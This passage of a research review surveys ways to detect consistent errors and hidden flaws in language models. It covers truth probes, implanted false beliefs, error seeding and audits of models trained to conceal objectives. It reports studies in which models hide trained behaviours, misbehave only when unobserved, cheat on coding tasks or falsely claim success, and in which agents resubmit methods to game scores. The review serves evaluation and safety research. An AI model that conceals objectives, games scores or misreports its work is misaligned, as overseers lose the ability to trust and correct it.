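2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. They often choose a layer near the middle and the statement's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole claim.
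3. They train a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.
4. They test the classifier on topics that were not in its training data.

If a₁ to a_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d the weights and b a constant, the probability is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d + b))

With two activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.5, the total is 2 and the probability is about 0.88.

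Researchers prefer a linear classifier because a more flexible one might compute the answer from other information in the activations. But even a linear classifier with 5,376 weights, trained on 1,600 statements, could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. A high score on the training statements therefore means little, and the test on new topics matters most.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a way to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and searched for a probe whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two made this quantity small:

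[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers, which suggested hidden knowledge. But a consistent false belief also satisfies the formula, because it rewards only consistency.

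Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself. Their probes transferred poorly between different kinds of task. They also sampled many answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. Sometimes the probe picked the right answer even though the model nearly always gave the same wrong one. This method needs the right answer to appear at least once, so it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues found that probes also lose accuracy on such errors.

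### What a probe may learn instead of truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a deeper problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the system might have enough information to work out what had happened. Its owners want a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

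The owners can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. A reporter that translates what the system knows would answer all of these correctly, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is wrong, and the owners have no correctly labelled examples of those cases to train on.

A truth probe has the same weakness. Almost every true statement in its training data is also widely believed and repeated in many documents. A probe that learned to recognise widely repeated claims would score just as well in training as one that recognised true ones. That probe would rate 31 March as the correct deadline even if the model also represented the new date.

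Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that probes learn substitutes for truth. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses from the characters and from the ordinary assistant. They tested eight existing probes and a new one of their own. The table gives results for the new probe and four of the existing ones on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as truer than right ones.

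| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | False answer made more likely | False answer follows the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
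| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes score well in the first column of results, but they could do so by recognising the prompt, because every false answer came from a character. In the second column, both answers follow the same prompt, so that clue is gone, and two of the probes fall below 0.5.

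In the last column, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the right answer and "[11]" as the wrong one. All four older probes tended to score the wrong answer higher, so they had partly learned to detect whether a response follows instructions. The new probe's perfect scores on the last two tests are less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove these confusions. They also found a probe that scored almost perfectly on all their tests for confusions in Gemma 4 but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so other confusions probably remain.

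The test in which the false answer is more likely than the true one matters most for consistent errors. A model repeats an answer because it assigns that answer a high probability, so a probe that tracks probability will tend to miss the errors an evaluator wants to find. These tests don't show how well any of the probes would detect a false belief, because Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

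### Finding hidden knowledge

Probes work best when a model writes something that conflicts with its normal answer. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Aristotle and Darwin. They used false statements that the person would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". They scaled each probe's scores so that 0 is its average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

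Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice changed how it spoke but raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers inserted one of these claims into a conversation as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended the claim 14% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time.

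Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Its probe scores for false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. It defended the false claims in a wider test set 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. It defended them slightly less often than a model given intensive character training, although its probe scores had moved more than twice as far. The probe and the behavioural test evidently measure different things. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

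Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled according to whether the model had stated something it believed to be false. They needed a working definition of belief, and counted a model as believing a claim if any of these held:

- The conversation contained clear evidence for it.
- The model made the claim once the researchers removed whatever was pressing it to answer otherwise.
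- The model could have done well in training only by treating the claim as true.

To apply the second criterion, they asked models multiple-choice questions ten times under neutral conditions and kept the questions that got the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pointed to another option. In models from Qwen3.5-9B upwards, their most complex probe could detect almost perfectly whether the answer after the hint matched the earlier one. They did about as well by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint and measuring the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", so an evaluator may not need a probe for this kind of hidden knowledge.

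The researchers also tested Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions, a subject on which such models are known to make false statements. A separate model from Anthropic judged which answers were false. The probes separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The probes were trained on conversations in which the text itself showed what was true, so this result is good evidence that they transfer to new kinds of falsehood.

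By the definition of belief, though, a model that gives 31 March as the tax deadline ten times out of ten, with nothing pressing it to do so, counts as believing the date. Even a perfect probe of this kind would therefore classify the answer as honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues write that their probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief". Unlike this error, most deliberate falsehoods contradict what the model believes. But the errors that Simhi and colleagues produced by rewording questions show that a model can also fail to give an answer it has stored when it has no reason to lie.

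### Finding doubt that the model leaves out

The simplest way to look for doubt is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, of which the model had answered 75.5% correctly. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It rejected roughly 680 answers, about five in six of them wrong, and missed about 1,200 other errors. An evaluator should check any answer the model rejects, but an answer it confirms is only moderately more likely to be right than its average answer.

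The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it receives the request to check. They compared these probes with the best prediction they could make from outputs such as stated confidence and token probabilities.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC from outputs | AUROC from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will confirm its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
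| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows measure how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict, not how well it detects errors. That verdict was wrong for 68% of the errors, so a probe that predicted it perfectly would still miss those errors. The results do show that the model has largely formed its verdict before anyone asks for it, and that its stated confidence leaves out much of this information.

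The last row does concern the truth. It covers 856 wrong answers that the model changed when given another chance, about a third of them to the right answer. The model's outputs did not indicate which changes would be correct, but the probe gave some indication. The corresponding score for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.774.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model uses this signal. When they scrambled the representation of the answer, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only those activations made no difference, because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

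Activations can also reveal a problem without showing whether it matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one earlier step with a wrong result. Probes detected the change with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. They still scored above 0.91 on types of error missing from their training data, such as a result ten times too large.

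But the same probes could not predict whether the wrong step would spoil the final answer. Their AUROCs on this task were between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The models' writing didn't help either, since four of the five never hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave extreme values, and they were wrong about as often when they reported very high confidence as when they reported very low confidence.

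The experiment's design made the inserted errors easy to detect but wrong final answers hard to predict. The wrong step contradicted numbers elsewhere in the prompt, so the model had a conflict to represent, whereas an outdated tax deadline may not conflict with anything. The models also solved less than a third of the problems even without an inserted error, which left few cases where the error could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even so, an evaluator told that a probe detects errors with an AUROC of 0.98 should ask whether "error" means a wrong final answer.

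Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a model can answer confidently without knowing the answer. The researchers traced groups of activations, which they call features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group leads the model to decline questions by default. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress that default and allow it to answer. But the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. When the researchers strengthened the features for declining, it apologised and did not name a paper.

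An evaluator could look for answers where the known-entity features are active but the model has little information about the specific fact. This search could find errors where the model's answer doesn't reflect its internal uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if the model has stored a specific false fact. Nobody has shown how many consistent errors it would catch. The researchers studied selected examples through a simplified copy of the model, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

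### Implanted false beliefs

To test whether probes can detect a false belief, researchers need a model that certainly has one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility, most of them in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true and had another model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

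| Class of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

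They compared this method with using a persuasive prompt to tell the model that the claim was true, and with directly editing the parameters that seemed to store the original fact.

The researchers first tested whether the model used the false fact when nobody mentioned it. One implanted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked that model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents usually applied their false facts in tasks like these, except for some of the egregious facts. Models given the persuasive prompt did too, but models that had been edited directly mostly did not.

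Slocum and colleagues next tested how firmly the models held the false beliefs. They told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a passage containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false beliefs, but the models trained on documents kept most of theirs and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

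Egregious falsehoods were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it wrong when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Comparing its answers could have exposed that error.

More reasoning also did little to weaken the false beliefs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the false facts, then told it to look for contradictions and let it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

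Finally, they trained a standard truth probe on the models' activations, using 200 statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the implanted facts. A fact counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. Most facts apart from the egregious ones met this criterion. An evaluator who relied on the probe would have approved the false version of those facts and rejected the correct one.

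The probe gave much the same result for the prompted models, even though they often abandoned the claim under pressure. A standard probe may therefore reflect a temporary assumption created by the prompt, so a reading of "true" doesn't prove a lasting belief.

The researchers then gave the probe an unusual advantage by training it on implanted facts with correct labels. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted to the set. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. These adversarial probes caught all the subtle and egregious falsehoods but missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

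Even the successes may overstate what a probe could do in practice. The false facts could differ from the others because of how the researchers implanted them. The researchers found that one probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained many more words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" than ordinary web pages did. The implanted true facts control for some of these differences, but not all.

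### Errors learned in ordinary training

A consistent error that has survived a developer's testing is probably plausible. The old tax deadline is more like the false events in Slocum and colleagues' study than the false law of gravity, since it fits everything else the model has learned about tax. The probes missed most of the false events even after training on correctly labelled examples of the same kind, so there are probably some naturally learned false beliefs that no linear probe can distinguish from true ones.

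The researchers could also use the probability a model gave a false fact before training to predict fairly well how firmly the model would come to believe it. Warnings at the top of each document that its contents were false reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. If ordinary training works the same way, an article that repeats a plausible myth to correct it might still help teach the model the myth.

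But implanted beliefs differ from natural ones in ways that could make the implanted ones either harder or easier to detect. The training documents all supported the false fact in great detail, whereas ordinary text often contains both the mistake and its correction. A model trained on ordinary text may therefore have internal signs of uncertainty about a mistake that are absent for an implanted belief, and a probe might find them. Tan and colleagues' probes scored well above 0.5 on naturally occurring consistent errors, so at least some of these errors differ internally from right answers.

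However, training on thousands of documents about one fact leaves traces. Early versions of the models sometimes mentioned the implanted subject when answering questions only distantly related to it. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the fact. Comparing its activations with those of the original model also showed what the documents were about, even when both models were processing unrelated text. Someone auditing a natural error has no earlier version of the model without the error to compare against, and nothing would lead the model to treat the error as surprising.

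A probe can still help evaluators decide what to check first. Suppose that in the running example the probe has an AUROC of 0.75, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The 1,000 answers it rates most suspect would then include about 170 of the 500 errors, compared with about 50 in a random 1,000. If the model represents its false tax rules exactly as it represents correct ones, the figure falls to about 50. The evaluator can't tell which is the case without checking some answers independently.

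### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it can be read without access to their activations. This reasoning may reveal a plan if the model is deliberately giving a wrong answer, but a mistaken model has no such plan. If it reasons from an outdated tax deadline, each step can follow from the one before, and a monitor looking for deception would correctly find none.

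A model's reasoning may contain signs of doubt that its answer leaves out. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected five answers to each of a set of questions about technical documents that define internet standards, and kept only cases where the answers met a strict test of agreement. When the model was wrong, its reasoning contained an average of 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 when it was right. Its reasoning was also longer when it was wrong, but length explains only part of the gap, since it used about 26 hedging words per 1,000 tokens when wrong and 16 when right. Its final answers were only about a third as long when it was wrong as when it was right.

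For models that behave this way, an evaluator could rank answers by how much the reasoning hedges. This should work better when a model ignores its own doubt than when it holds a false belief. Doubt in the reasoning didn't usually lead the model to correct itself. Lu and colleagues found that the model often returned to a mistaken claim and became more confident in it. When questions contained false statements, the model clearly rejected the error in only 92 of 863 cases.

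Slocum and colleagues saw something similar with implanted beliefs. In one example, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but settled on 450°F. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most about 10% of its reasoning. An evaluator who read only the conclusion would miss the rejected alternative. If the reasoning mentions both 31 March and 30 April, the evaluator can look up which date is correct.

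### Tracing an answer to its source

Even when a model has no internal conflict or visible doubt, an evaluator can try to trace where its answer came from. One approach is to divide the reasoning into separate claims and check each against an outside source. For example, a long tax calculation may be hard to verify as a whole, but anyone can look up the deadline or the tax rate it uses.

Correcting a flawed step in a model's reasoning doesn't always fix the answer. When Lu and colleagues edited the mistaken part of the reasoning and let the model continue, the final outcome changed in only 22.5% of cases. The model sometimes reintroduced the error or reached the same conclusion another way. The flawed step that an evaluator finds in the text may therefore not be what produced the answer. But a false claim in the reasoning is still a good reason to distrust the conclusion, even if something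 else produced it.

Another approach, training-data attribution, looks for the documents that taught the model its answer. The simplest version searches the training text for passages that contain the same claim. A more elaborate one estimates how the answer's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. In simplified form, the estimate is

influence ≈ g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

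Here g_answer lists how the log-probability of the answer changes with each of the model's parameters, and g_document does the same for the document. H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely. Large models have too many parameters for an exact calculation, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In the larger models, the most influential documents were more often related to the answer by theme than by wording, so a search for matching phrases could miss them.

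Both versions require the training data, which most leading developers do not publish. They also show which documents support an answer, not whether it is true, since a model learns its right answers from documents too. Counting those documents could even make a wrong answer look more reliable, because many documents repeat common falsehoods.

The documents carry information that the model's answer lacks, such as who wrote them and when, and an evaluator can use it to look for errors even when the model has no doubt about its answer. Suppose a search finds 400 pages that give the tax deadline as 31 March and 15 that give it as 30 April. If all 15 are more recent than the other 400, the law has probably changed, and the evaluator can look for the new statute. If hundreds of pages repeat a medical claim but all cite one paper, the evaluator can check whether the journal has retracted that paper.

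## Measuring what the checks would catch and combining their results

A model can pass every check described so far and still have a serious consistent error. How reassuring a clean result is depends on the check's detection rate, the share of real errors of a given kind that it flags. An evaluator can estimate this rate by running the check on known errors and counting how many it flags.

### Planting known errors

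Suppose experts have verified a model's answers to 400 tax questions. The evaluator replaces 20 of the right answers with false ones, keeps a private list of the changes, and gives all 400 to the reviewers, who may be people or AI judges. The reviewers should not know which or how many answers are false, because people who expect errors look harder for them. If the reviewers flag 15 of the 20 false answers, their detection rate is 75%.

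Software engineers call this error seeding and use it to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the same reviewers flag 30 genuine errors in the model's other answers. If they find genuine errors at the same 75% rate as planted ones, there were 30 / 0.75 = 40 to begin with, and 10 remain. If they find genuine errors at half that rate, there were 80, and 50 remain.

A small test leaves a lot of room for luck. Reviewers who find all 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of 14%, because

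(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so reviewers who miss 14% of such errors would find all 20 about one time in twenty. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The formula is the one given earlier for audit sizes, so lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 planted errors with none missed. If the reviewers miss 2 of the 20, the bound rises to 28%. The calculation treats the errors as independent, so 20 false answers that all rest on one outdated deadline are worth little more than a single planted error.

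The evaluator also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who flags every answer will find every planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI reviewing systems. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort found the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.5 found 66, but it wrote 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were justified. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

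Human reviewers can do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. We can't estimate a general detection rate from one flaw, but the 78 reviews that didn't mention it would have looked like strong evidence that it wasn't there.

### Making planted errors resemble consistent ones

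Litvak's first set of planted errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. He made later sets harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be others.

Planted errors also tend to contradict something else in the same document. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the test's designers changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the correct figure in the results. The contradiction makes scoring easy because it proves the planted figure is wrong, but it also lets a careful reader find the error without knowing anything about the subject. But a model that has learned an outdated tax deadline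 will use it throughout a document, so nothing in the document contradicts it.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers at three levels of severity. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Detection generally rose with severity, so an overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors in the test. Each system also reviewed an unaltered copy of every paper, and most had false-alarm rates below 10%.

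*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers that each contained one altered finding, result or conclusion. Its best system found far fewer errors than the best systems in the other tests.

| Test | Planted errors | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100, including deletions | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177, from subtle to blatant | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180, from subtle to blatant | 81% |
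| *ProReviewer* | 115, one per paper | 27% |

These tests used different reviewing systems, so the errors account for only part of the difference. But GPT-5.5 with the same detailed instructions found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one subject holds in another.

The best errors to plant are probably real ones. The evaluator can collect wrong answers that earlier models gave every time and that reviewers accepted until a later event or a primary source exposed them. The outdated rules and retracted findings suggested earlier for targeted tests would also work. The evaluator then writes each false answer in the model's usual style, with its usual confidence, and changes any related statements to agree with it. To test a resampling check, the evaluator must put the same false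 answer in every sample.

Even this collection leaves out errors that nobody has discovered. Discarding planted errors that a particular model finds easily also makes the test unfair to that model. Litvak suggests correcting for difficulty by giving more weight to detected errors of types that systems usually miss. If systems find only 10% of one type, each error found counts as ten. He acknowledges that this fails for types that no system finds, because there are no detections to weight.

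### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), human teams investigated a model the researchers had trained to seek high reward in unintended ways and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate for auditors like these could be from about 19% to 99%.

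Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or criticising proposed AI regulation, and then trained the models not to admit it. The investigator questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

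The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% when the model had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. An auditor who tested a method only on the easier models would expect it to find more than twice as many flaws in the harder ones as it actually would.

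It is hard to say which group is closer to a natural consistent error. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit, and the work on implanted false beliefs also suggests this. Training a model not to confess makes auditing harder. A model with a consistent error has nothing to confess, so an investigator who asks about the tax deadline will get the wrong date.

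The tools sometimes produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool identified internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. *ProReviewer* also recorded some errors in its working log and then left them out of the final review. The evaluator should therefore measure the detection rate from the final verdict, because the people deciding on deployment will read that.

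Other kinds of check can find flaws that questioning misses. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt produced the bad behaviour about as often in these models as in control models that lacked the hidden flaw. The researchers then trained both groups on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. In all five cases, the model with the hidden flaw learned the behaviour more readily than its control.

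With this method, the auditor doesn't need to find the prompt that triggers the behaviour, but does need to name the behaviour in advance. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. They studied behaviours such as laziness and ignoring risks, so it is unclear whether the method would reveal a false belief about a fact.

### What one or more passes are worth

Once an evaluator has a detection rate, Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean result. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious consistent error. A check passes 95% of sound models and 50% of flawed ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed is

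(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 12%

If the model fails the check, the chance that it is flawed rises to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%. A check that passed flawed models as often as sound ones would leave that chance at 20% whatever the result. Resampling is almost as uninformative when the model makes the same error every time.

Suppose the model passes three checks of this quality. If the checks are independent, meaning that a flawed model's result on one doesn't change its chance of passing the others, a flawed model passes all three 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. A sound model passes all three 85.7% of the time, and the chance that the model is flawed falls to about 3.5%. If the three checks always give the same result, the last two add no evidence, and the chance stays at about 12%.

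Most real sets of checks lie between these extremes. Suppose each check still passes half of all flawed models, but 30% of flawed models have an error that none of the three checks can detect, and the checks work independently on the rest.

| Relation between the checks | Flawed models that pass all three | Sound models that pass all three | Chance of a flaw after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
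| Independent | 12.5% | 85.7% | 3.5% |
| A shared blind spot for 30% of flawed models | 31.6% | 85.7% | 8.4% |
| Always the same result | 50% | 95% | 11.6% |

With the shared blind spot, adding more checks of the same kind could never bring the chance below about 7%, even if sound models always passed. The evaluator can't see this limit from the separate detection rates, because they are 50% in every row. To find it, the evaluator has to run all the checks on the same planted errors and count the errors that every check misses.

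Litvak's results show why this count matters. The eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, many more than the best one found alone. But if their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed a typical error only about once in 6,500 times, so they would have been expected to miss none of the 100 rather than seven. Among AI judges, whose errors are often correlated, combining can add almost no accuracy. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

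Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different information, and a source of evidence helps most where the model's own knowledge is weak. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested systems on astrophysics papers, one that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. On machine-learning papers, retrieval gave no advantage, apparently because the models had already learned that literature.

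### Research that nobody can grade reliably

The calculation above depends on someone being able to recognise a planted error when a check flags it. This is hardest in AI safety research, which developers increasingly want AI systems to do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. It argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

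Their final product, an overall safety assessment, estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Making this estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty shows about a far more capable model in use. Researchers can't safely settle that question by giving a dangerous model the chance to cause serious harm and watching what it does.

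Some errors would occur in individual pieces of research. Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent trained on flawed human approval will tend to make mistakes that later reviewers also approve. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time, but they acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

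Other errors would come from combining results that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all provide evidence against scheming but share an unrecognised assumption about how AI agents work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial chance of scheming is 20%, a safe model always gets a reassuring result, and each paper would give a scheming model a reassuring result half the time. Ten reassuring results from independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. Treating the papers as independent would therefore understate the risk about a hundredfold.

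Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI agents may make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby revealing to the model that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same parameters and training data may make the same mistakes.
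- They can produce far more research, which puts pressure on reviewers and makes connections between results harder to trace.
- Their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Experiments show that models share errors and that training models on human approval can make them mislead people, but the claim about arguments beyond human understanding is a prediction. The paper doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers miss in AI research than in human research. Its case also rests partly on the lack of safe feedback. Physicists could discard the aether theory once experiments counted against it, but a wrong assessment of a dangerous AI system might lead to disaster before anyone could correct it.

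The paper discusses two ways to train agents for such work. The first is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over. Nobody can measure directly whether it has, because that would require grading the hard task. The second way is to improve human supervision, for example by breaking a hard judgement into easier parts. Some of those parts would still need judgement, and someone would have to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

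Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments that an evaluator could run now. A team could give an agent the notes from a finished research project that the agent can't have seen in training, and compare its conclusions with the known result. Non-experts could assess work that is hard for them but easy for a specialist, and their assessments could be compared with the specialist's answers. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers for a second team to find with AI help. This last experiment applies the planted-error method to research and would show which kinds of error each review process misses.

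### Automated research on measurable failures

Automated researchers can already make progress where success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten known problems in small models. These included deception, flattery and "concealing uncertainty", in which a model answers confidently when it should signal that it does not know. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods and testing them on several benchmarks.

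The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark, also unknown to them, tested whether the improvement was general. The highest-scoring methods beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems. The gains also held in models up to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every problem, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, since the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates its score.

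These results are evidence against a general claim that AI systems can't do useful safety research. They do not refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns research without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such research. They also say that their benchmarks only approximate behaviour in real use, that the methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and that the improvements might not survive further training on other tasks. Rare or unknown failures are a separate problem, because nobody has defined a score for an agent to improve.

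They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The count includes only cases that the monitor flagged and a second review confirmed. If those two steps together caught half of all cheating, the true number would be about 78, so the count is hard to interpret without a detection rate. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that a more determined agent might.

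### Debate and task decomposition

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each system is meant to expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would miss alone.

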